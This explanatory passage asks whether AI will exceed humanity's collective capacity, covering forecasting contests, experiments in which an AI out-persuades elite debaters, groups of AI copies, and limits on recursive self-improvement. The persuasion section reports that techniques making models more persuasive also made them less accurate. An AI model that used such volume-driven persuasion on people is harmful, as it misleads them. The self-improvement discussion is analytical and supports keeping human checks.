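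No amount of intelligence can get around the limit that chaos places on prediction. The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, gives chaos as one reason why superintelligence might disappoint. But the limit need not be near what people can do. Weather is chaotic, yet forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade since the 1980s through better satellites, models and computers.

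It also isn't clear that human affairs behave like the weather. Nobody has measured how quickly a small mistake about a country's present state grows into a large mistake in predicting its next election. Smith himself raises the possibility of "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but short of chaos. His example is language, where linguists looked for simple laws of conversation for decades without much success, and then language models learned to converse anyway. If politics has cloud laws, human forecasters may be far from the limit.

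### Forecasting: a ceiling or a crossing?

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, AI systems were clearly worse than the best people at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they lost by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935).

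The points are logarithmic, so a 20-point gap means, roughly, that the professionals typically gave 22% more probability to what happened than the bots did. A 0.26-point gap means about a quarter of one per cent more.

AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. One of them won the summer 2026 Cup, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) notes that no AI had won it before. However, participants choose how much effort to put into the Cup, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. In the stricter summer comparison, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

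The prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't meaningfully outperformed them. But this tie could mean either that both have reached the irreducible error or that AI is passing human level as it continues to improve.

The gap shrank by nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and then by one. Either a ceiling or noise could produce that pattern, and the scores alone can't show which. In spring the teams shared 99 questions, and the result was uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, so the bots could have been two points better than the professionals without anyone being able to tell.

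The teams' frequent disagreement is better evidence. If both had reached the irreducible error using the same information, both would have given the true probabilities, and their forecasts would have been identical. But Metaculus reports that in spring the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The confidence interval implies that the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question.

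When two equally accurate forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than they do, so there is room for improvement. Suppose one says 0.6 and the other 0.8. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, whereas a forecast of 0.7 would have scored 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.50 and the forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49. In general, averaging two forecasts a and b improves on their mean score by (a − b)²/4, whether or not the event happens. Averaging also improves logarithmic scores, though the formula is different. So the teams that tied in spring had not reached the limit of accuracy. But the improvement this proves possible is small, only 0.0025 on the Brier scale when the teams differ by ten percentage points.

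Forecasts that keep missing in the same direction are another sign of room for improvement. Irreducible error has no consistent direction, so a forecaster who is too low year after year could do better by aiming higher. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certifies the proof of one of them, which Alpöge found with Claude. One surprise at 5% proves little, but if Alexander is right about the pattern, both people and machines are still far from the limit in forecasting AI progress.

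De Neufville also thinks AI forecasters are well below their ceiling, because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to read certain web pages that people can. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so one might discount this a little, but the argument that AI's advantage lies in fast research seems right. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take a person a week. Preseen's system worked through election results in Amharic to answer one question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels. People often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. If that is the main role of judgement in forecasting, part of the human limit is computational.

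### Beating the market

ForecastBench gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation. It also stresses that superforecasters are a reference point and that AI systems may exceed them.

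Parity on the market questions may be weak evidence of equal skill, because two forecasters who both rely on the market price will get similar scores whether or not either has any skill. *The copier line* compares all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human and machine, with the market price they were shown. None demonstrably beat it, and 442 did worse.

A market price is also a better approximation of human collective capacity than ten professionals are, because it combines the judgement of everyone who bets. Measured against market prices, AI had not demonstrably surpassed people on ForecastBench. The comparison will become less useful as AI systems do more of the trading, since the price will then reflect their judgement too.

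All of these contests use questions of the form "will X happen by a certain date?" Decision-makers more often want to know what would happen if they did X. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and specialists still thought in November that the systems trailed the best people. The institute is testing whether AI can predict the effect of a single change in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game and play it again. Researchers can't rerun history, so the irreducible error of a causal forecast about the real world is very hard to estimate.

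### Persuasion

The results on persuasion are clearer, and they are worse for the thesis. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

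Some of the human persuaders had won their places through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, they returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

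| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. So even the best of these people were well below the limit of how much someone's opinion can be changed in 15 minutes.

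The AI's advantage came from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. An earlier project that Hackenburg led in 2025, with almost 77,000 participants and 19 language models, also found that models persuaded best when they included a lot of information. The techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

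This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but it also fits part of their view. At equal speed and length, the AI's arguments worked no better than a good debater's, which suggests that people may be near the limit for a short message. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for an exception where people merely run out of patience, and slow typing is arguably a similar limitation. In a real campaign, though, a persuader who writes five times as much is more effective.

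Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest remains untested. People lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. The last of the four experiments comes closer to a test because it involved real money. The AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. But people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to charity tests for that reason in 2025. An experiment that could settle the question would be unethical.

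The experiments also compared the AI with individuals, whereas the prediction was mainly about teams with simple tools. Five debaters sharing a file of prepared paragraphs could probably send 300 relevant words within a minute, so they might well match the AI in one conversation, though not in a million at once.

### Judgement

Smith suggests that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things they are specialised in, such as finding patterns in very little data and turning them into intuition or judgement. Smith's example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but like any other bright person when discussing where to have lunch. On this view, AI will get better than Tao at mathematics but may never get much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.

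The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes, argues more generally that intelligence has a maximum, because he sees it as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference past some point. Chollet accepts that individual people aren't quite at the maximum and that machines have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of the benefits of that speed and memory from external tools.

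Smith's main evidence is that chatbots don't seem to have become much more intelligent in conversation, even though they have improved greatly at mathematics and code. That might be because there is little room to improve in conversation, or equally because we can't recognise better judgement, at least until we see how things turn out. A friend whose advice is right 80% of the time sounds much like one whose advice is right 70% of the time.

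Lunch recommendations also seem to be limited more by information than by intelligence. Tao doesn't know what thousands of people with your tastes thought of every restaurant in town. A system that did might make noticeably better recommendations without being any cleverer.

### Small gains and better data

Even if people are close to the limit, a small improvement can be worth a lot in competition. If a betting market puts the probability of the earlier event at 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7, the market's Brier score is only 0.01 worse than perfect. But a bettor who knows the true probability can pay 60p for a ticket that is worth 70p on average. If that bettor finds a hundred such independent bets and stakes a quarter of the remaining money on each, a typical result (70 wins and 30 losses) multiplies the starting money by almost nine.

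In practice, large bets move the price and other bettors copy whatever works, so nobody could keep profiting this way for long. If everyone has the same AI forecaster, it gives nobody an edge. The example shows only that a seemingly negligible difference in accuracy can still determine who makes money.

Small gains in accuracy also compound over long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance is 90%. Room for improvement that looks trivial in a single decision may therefore be large in a project with hundreds of them, unless people can catch and correct their mistakes along the way.

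The irreducible error can also fall, because it is irreducible only for a given set of information. Suppose that new data divide the events with a 0.7 probability into two equal groups, and that the true probability is 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other. A perfect forecaster's expected score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. This improvement of 0.04 is four times what a forecaster gains by correcting a forecast of 0.6 to 0.7 without new data.

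Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as one of their examples, and election data could certainly improve. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, while a poll of 100,000 has a margin of about 0.3. AI interviewers might make the larger poll affordable, but they would still have to reach the voters who never answer pollsters.

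## Groups of people compared with groups of AI systems

Chess champions, forecasters and debaters compete alone or in small teams, but most human achievements took far larger groups. To surpass human collective capacity, AI would have to outperform those groups too. The difficulty depends partly on what makes groups of people capable and on whether AI systems can form groups that work as well.

### What people gain from working together

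The simplest advantage of a group is that it can do more work than one person. AI Impacts adds several others. Specialists can together make things that none of them could make alone, and teaching someone a method usually takes less effort than letting them work it out. Members also catch one another's mistakes. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups succeeded much more often. Most of the suggestions that the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the person who made the suggestion rejected it.

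Part of a group's advantage can come from who is in it. If one person in seven can solve a puzzle, a random group of four includes at least one solver 46% of the time, even if the members never help each other. Larger groups don't always do better. In a 1952 experiment with the game Twenty Questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

Experiments like these last an hour or two, so they leave out writing, institutions and everything one generation learns from another. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. The accounting system worked even though the scribe didn't understand what it did for the economy.

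Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study how cultures evolve, call a society a "collective brain". They argue that most new ideas come from combining and improving what other people already know, and that the speed of innovation depends on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and methods differ.

A society can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many older members of the Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors presumably had brains as good as their parents', but they no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again.

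Larger groups are less vulnerable to such losses. Suppose each practitioner of a craft has a 90% chance of passing it on. With one practitioner per generation, the craft survives ten generations about 35% of the time. With three, it survives about 99% of the time, as long as one success is enough to bring the number back to three. Anthropologists disagree about how closely the complexity of a society's tools follows its population size, but few doubt that people depend on knowledge they could never have worked out alone.

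### Brains or civilisation?

François Chollet used this dependence to argue against an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design better and better AI systems. His 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* makes roughly the following case:

1. A brain becomes capable only in a suitable environment. Someone who grew up without human culture would achieve very little.
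2. Human brains have barely changed in tens of thousands of years, while human abilities have grown enormously. The growth came from civilisation, where most of our intelligence now resides.
3. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own. If anyone does it, it will be civilisation as a whole, and a single AI system would be one more contributor.
4. Science already improves itself, since better instruments help scientists build better instruments. Chollet thinks it has still progressed at a roughly steady pace, despite exponentially growing resources.

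Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of an intelligence explosion, replied the same year that chimpanzees share a planet with human civilisation and get almost nothing out of it. Even a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn science. So brain design matters enormously, and a mind better designed than ours might get much more out of the same civilisation than we do.

Both seem to be right about people, who need a human brain to use a culture and a culture to achieve much with the brain. It is less clear whether Chollet's argument applies to machines. Language models train on civilisation's writings, so they start with much of the intelligence that he locates outside the brain. AlphaGo Zero did not need the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries.

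The essay also doesn't imply a limit on machine intelligence. Chollet allowed that people might collectively develop superhuman AI over centuries, and denied only that such an AI could then design a greater one by itself. His argument is about a single machine, so it has little bearing on a million machines that read each other's work, which would themselves be something like a civilisation.

### One champion against fifty thousand people

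In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against the public. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the public's moves, with a day for each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Most of the voters were far weaker than Kasparov, and a simple vote would have repeated their shared mistakes. They did so well because they were organised. Four young players recommended moves, and voters usually followed the advice of one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, who gathered analysis from an online forum. She also found a new move in the opening that made the game unusually complicated. Late in the game, one of her recommendations did not arrive in time, and the voters chose a weaker move.

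Pooling let the group examine more positions than any member could and find errors in the analysis before they mattered, but it didn't give the group Kasparov's judgement about which positions were worth having. The result is better evidence about how to organise a crowd than about the limit of human ability, because humanity's collective capacity includes its best individuals. In chess in 1999, that limit was probably Kasparov working with a team of strong assistants, which is how champions prepared for title matches.

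### A workforce of copies

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power:

- They can take in and produce information faster. Present language models read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- They can keep more in mind and memorise more.
- They can move to a better computer.
- Anyone with the files can copy them exactly, including their memories.
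- They can share what they learn directly.

Copying is probably the most important of these for groups. Suppose an AI agent spends a week learning a company's software, and the company then makes 1,000 copies of it to fix 1,000 faults. Every copy starts with that week's experience. A thousand human engineers would each need to spend a week learning the software first, which adds up to about 19 years of work. Copies also can't lose a skill the way the Polar Inuit did, provided someone keeps a backup.

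Identical systems can also share what they learn. If each copy tries something different, a training program can average the resulting adjustments to their neural networks and apply the average to every copy. This has limits, because a record of someone's actions doesn't always show the reasons for them. For example, someone who learns from a film of a driver braking may not be able to tell what the driver saw.

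Fast communication could make an organisation flatter. If a manager can work closely with only ten people, a firm of 10,000 needs four layers of staff below the chief executive. If each step upwards loses a tenth of the relevant information, only about two-thirds reaches the top. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. But they also mention Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has benefits, because it forces people to compress their knowledge into abstract ideas. Machines without that constraint may never need to.

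These advantages are a reason to think that a group of AI systems could surpass human organisations even if no member was cleverer than a person. DeepMind's standard for superintelligence requires doing 200,000 person-years of expert work within one year. An AI system as able as one of those experts, but ten times as fast and working 168 hours a week instead of 40, would do the work of 42 of them. About 4,800 copies would meet the standard if they could divide the work as well as the experts could.

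There might be far more copies than that. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would allow ten billion instances for each one that can run today. They expect the cost of running a given AI system to fall by a factor of four each year even if investment stops growing, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. More advanced systems may each need much more computing power, which would reduce the number of copies. They still find it "hard to argue" that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would not amount to superintelligence.

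A group of copies could have a huge number of members and nearly perfect transmission, which are two of Henrich and Muthukrishna's three conditions. It is weaker on the third, variation, because copies of one model may not differ enough to learn much from each other.

### A thousand copies with the same blind spots

Suppose N members of a group each estimate some quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

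σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ² / N. Comparing the two shows how many independent members the group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

As the number of members N grows, the equivalent number of independent members approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' errors, and never exceeds it. With r = 0.5, 1,000 copies are equivalent to 1,000/500.5, or about two independent members, and a million copies are still equivalent to only about two. With r = 0.1, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about ten. The limit exists because voting or averaging removes the part of the error that differs between members and leaves the part they share.

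Adding different models to a group helps much more than adding copies of the same one. If the errors of ten models from different developers have a correlation of 0.1, a group with one copy of each is equivalent to 5.3 independent members, compared with two for the thousand copies of a single model.

The formula applies to people too. Before October 2026, for example, ten mathematicians asked whether n log n was the best possible speed for multiplication would have given much the same wrong answer as a thousand. Groups of AI systems are at a disadvantage only if their errors are more correlated than those of a human group.

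It also describes only one way of using a group, in which everyone answers the same question and someone combines the answers. If a thousand copies each translate a different chapter, they translate a thousand chapters, however correlated their mistakes are. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, only one member of the group needs to succeed. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt will almost certainly prove it at least once in 1,000 separate attempts. But if a blind spot makes the theorem impossible for the model, all 1,000 attempts will fail.

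### What another agent adds

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures how quickly groups of language models become redundant. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that each person pulls less hard on a rope as more people join in. In the experiments, up to 30 agents answered a question independently, then read each other's answers and revised their own twice. Bertalanič and Fortuna converted the variety of the final answers into an effective number of agents, which is one if all the agents agree. They then fitted a curve to estimate the highest effective number that debating agents could reach, however many took part.

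| Test | Copies of a small model | Copies of a larger model | Three small models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Debate itself made the agents more alike on the arithmetic problems. When each of 30 agents saw only its own earlier answer, the group was equivalent to about six agents, compared with 1.8 when they debated. Accuracy rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% whether or not the agents saw each other's answers, so the improvement came from reconsidering the problem. On these problems, agents that read answers to unrelated questions were about as varied as agents that read only their own answers.

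These numbers make the groups look a little worse than they are, because agents that agree on the correct answer also count as redundant. One reasoning model in the study got 87% of the multiple-choice questions right by itself, so five copies of it were bound to agree most of the time. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found similar limits when they measured whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, which doesn't depend on how many different wrong answers there are. Nearly all their models were small, and the questions were short.

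*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also found that adding identical agents soon brings little improvement, and that two different agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. It gives more reason to think that variety can come from a single model, because it counts different prompts and tools, as well as different models, as sources of diversity. Among the methods Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit.

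Adding agents can worsen performance on some tasks. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups that worked well at first improved as they grew, up to a best size, then declined. On abstract algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by about 27% as the number of agents rose from one to eight, apparently because repetition and conflicting approaches easily disrupt a chain of reasoning. Accuracy on factual questions also fell at first, but larger groups could recover some of the loss by bringing in more knowledge.

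Communication also takes a lot of computation. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, the amount of reading grows with the square of the group's size, and the same experiments found that computing use followed this pattern. A thousand agents that each wrote 1,000 words would have to read about a billion words in total. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups typically use three to ten times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens are used to give several agents the same background, to send messages, and to write summaries when one agent hands work to another. A fair test would therefore allow the single agent three to ten times as long to think.

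The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, while keeping tools, prompts and computing power the same. Whether a group helped depended on how well its organisation suited the task, and a poor match made results worse. Average performance rose with the capability of the underlying model under every form of organisation, so developers can usually improve a group by improving its members.

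The most impressive result from a large group fits this pattern, because it came in a field where agents can try many approaches at once and a computer can check the outcome. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the question had been open for about 90 years. The run took 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as about 440 years of full-time human work. That is about 0.2% of the 200,000 person-years in DeepMind's standard.

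It would be more useful to know how the result depended on the number of agents. If 100 agents could have found the proof in a few months, the other 9,900 only saved time. But they may have been necessary if the proof needed an approach that only one agent in thousands would try.

### Swarms, stupidity and mixed societies

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam thinks that more agents mostly save time. Large numbers of agents are good at solving many problems faster, but experiments show that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as more agents are added, and may stop altogether. Naam extends the measured curves to a billion agents and finds that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume gains that are orders of magnitude larger. It is therefore hard to see how even billions of copies of present models could make one breakthrough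 after another on the hardest problems.

The measurements support Naam's view of copies that answer the same question. The October mathematics results also fit his view, since OpenAI attributes nearly all of them to single agents. But extrapolating from small groups to a billion agents is very uncertain, as predicting the modern economy from a few people working in a room would have been. Naam says he would like more experimental data and expects to revise his view as it comes in. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wonders how much this affects AI progress while individual models keep improving.

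A group of agents whose only advantage was saving time could still surpass human collective capacity on some tasks, because the definition of that capacity includes the time allowed. Naam's argument is strongest against the idea that having many copies can make up for an ability that every copy lacks.

AI systems may also get better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many groups of agents depended on elaborate prompts, and expected developers to train agents for teamwork instead. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected people to have to design organisations for their agents with great care. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he says he was wrong and now thinks that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement, but it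 is a reason to doubt that results from untrained groups of small models will hold for long. However, training agents to cooperate wouldn't by itself make their errors less alike.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy. They expect the next one to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, in groups that form and dissolve as tasks require. They reject the picture of one enormous mind that improves itself without limit.

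As part of their evidence, they cite research in which individual reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate in their written reasoning, with different voices questioning and correcting one another. Rewarding a model only for accurate answers made this more common, and prompting it to reason as a conversation improved its accuracy. A single agent may therefore already get some of the benefits of a group, which could help explain why adding more copies of it often achieves so little.

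Powerful AI may be social, as Evans and colleagues argue, but that would not necessarily limit it to near human level. The history they describe also does not show that people will remain useful members of institutions, since every earlier institution consisted of people because nothing else could do the work. They say that humans will stay involved, and they propose courts, audits and checks and balances for groups of people and AI systems, partly so that no concentration of intelligence regulates itself. Preventing such self-regulation is a good reason to keep people in these institutions even if the work would go faster without them.

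Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, doubts that groups of AI agents will become superintelligent just because groups of people achieve more than individuals. In a March 2026 blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups also produce collective stupidity. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed collective stupidity for long enough to create the knowledge that AI systems learned from, and that the two may now cancel out. People and AI agents would then face the same limit. He cites diminishing returns on academic research as evidence, but doesn't claim to know whether the limit exists.

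The mathematics results of the following months are evidence against such a limit, at least in fields with a reliable way to check answers. A proof checker stops a mistake from spreading, however many agents believe it. Holme's worry is more serious where agents can judge an idea only by asking each other, and the debate experiments showed that they readily come to agree.

Holme also warns against arguments from analogy with human society, including his own, because AI systems may stop resembling the people they learned from. Relatedly, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that people designed institutions assuming human-speed oversight would be enough. The paper predicts that some institutions will become mixtures of people and AI agents, and that others will consist only of agents where that is faster or cheaper.

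## Experiments and human work as limits on AI-driven research

Improving AI is a kind of research, so AI systems that can do research can help build better ones. If nothing slowed this down, AI might quickly pass humanity's collective capacity. But practical limits could hold it near that level for years, even if nothing in principle prevents it from going further. Developers may have to wait for experiments and for people to do the work that AI can't. They may also run out of easy ideas or of reliable ways to tell whether a new system is better.

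### How AI could speed up its own improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic hasn't reached that point and doesn't consider it inevitable, but it already delegates a growing share of its development work to AI. Ord uses the term more broadly to include cases where people still do almost all of the work.

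Each improvement may shorten the wait for the next one. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in which AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI researchers now run twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

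Ord points out that computers in Solomonoff's example reach infinite speed only because the time for each trip round the loop, which he calls the "generation time", shrinks to zero. He thinks it almost certainly has a minimum. An AI agent can rewrite some of its own supporting software in seconds, but better training methods take months and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. If the minimum were three months per doubling, computers in the example would still become sixteen times as fast every year. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite speed, but it wouldn't keep AI near human level.

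### Waiting for people

Human work could be a tighter limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many tasks, of which AI can do a share *a* and *L* human researchers have to do the rest. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *s* is below one, the scarcest task limits overall progress. For example, a laboratory with a thousand times as much code gains little if nobody can decide what to test.

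When s is 0.5, the total time research takes is the sum of the times its tasks take, so the slowest tasks take up most of it. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. Those tasks then take no time, which makes research ten times as fast. The researchers can also move to the remaining 10% of the tasks, so each of those gets ten times as many people and goes ten times as fast. The laboratory can therefore do at most 100 times as much research as its people could do alone.

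For any s below one, the most research that L people can do with unlimited computing power is

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − s)).

| Elasticity s | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × L | 10 × L | 100 × L |
| 0.3 | 2.7 × L | 27 × L | 720 × L |
| 0.5 | 4 × L | 100 × L | 10,000 × L |
| 0.61 | 6 × L | 370 × L | 134,000 × L |
| 0.83 | 59 × L | 760,000 × L | 580 billion × L |

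At full automation, 1 − a is zero and the bound disappears, because no task has to wait for a person. The last few per cent of automation therefore raise the limit far more than the first half does. With s at 0.5, automating the first 50% of tasks raises the limit fourfold, while going from 90% to 99% raises it a hundredfold.

Few laboratories would get near the higher limits, because computing power is finite. Tadepalli shows that output also can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers, and enough computers to do the work of 9,000 more, can do at most ten times as much as its researchers could alone, even where the limit in the table is higher.

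Even so, the human bottleneck wouldn't necessarily keep research near the level of human groups. At 90% automation and an elasticity of 0.5, 1,000 researchers with enough computing power could do the work of 100,000. The bottleneck would be severe only if the elasticity were low or automation stalled early.

### How easily can tasks replace one another?

The evidence on s is limited. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Comparable models use 0.5 to 0.67, but those values are based on studies of how machines replace workers in whole economies. Estimates for AI research itself, where the inputs are computing power and researchers' labour, range from no substitution to easy substitution.

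Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, infers a value for s from Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of their time. If s were zero, researchers could use more code only in proportion to their other work. Even instant coding would at most have doubled that other work, so they would have had a use for only twice as much code. At s = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding 114 times as fast, with people spending only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that s is at least 0.5. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents let each researcher get about 2.5 times as much done.

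This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and researchers may ask for things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. If the amount of useful code only doubled, the argument for a minimum value of s fails. Kwa thinks such large distortions are unlikely, but some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

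Another way to estimate s would be to compare growth in code with growth in finished products. Suppose a company wrote 2.8 times as much code as before but released only 30% more software. If coding were half the work of producing a release and the amount of other work had stayed the same, s would be about 0.3, which implies a much tighter bottleneck than Kwa infers. The estimate would be rough, since a release can contain more or better features than the one before.

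### Waiting for experiments

Some research has to wait for physical processes, however few people it needs. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of its cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Similarly, a cure for cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate of such experiments, but it can't make living systems respond sooner.

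A better success rate could still save a lot of time. Suppose a laboratory tests one drug at a time and each trial takes a year. If one candidate in ten works, finding a successful drug takes ten years on average. If an AI system picks better candidates and half of them work, it takes two years. Even perfect choices would take one year, because the drug would still need a trial. The laboratory could also run several trials at once if it had the money and enough patients. AI can sometimes replace the experiment, as AlphaFold did for many protein shapes.

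AI would have to wait for clinical trials just as a human team does, so it might be far better than people at designing drugs and still develop them only a few times as fast.

If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested hypotheses will pile up and testing will become the bottleneck. But the longer list may also give scientists better hypotheses to choose from.

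AI research has an advantage here because most of its experiments run on computers. But they use a lot of computing power, and researchers who work faster don't create more of it. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI research rises with

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With the same computers, doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour, and a hundred times as much labour would raise the pace only about thirteenfold. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

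### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Mukunda cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress in chips looked steady for decades because companies kept hiring more people to work on it.

Chip density doubled roughly twenty times in that period, so despite the large total rise in researchers, each doubling needed only about 15% more of them than the one before. If AI systems did all the research, and each doubling let companies run twice as many of them, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the need for them. Companies would still have to build the factories, which takes years and gets more expensive with each generation. In this example, construction is more likely to stop self-improvement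 than a lack of ideas.

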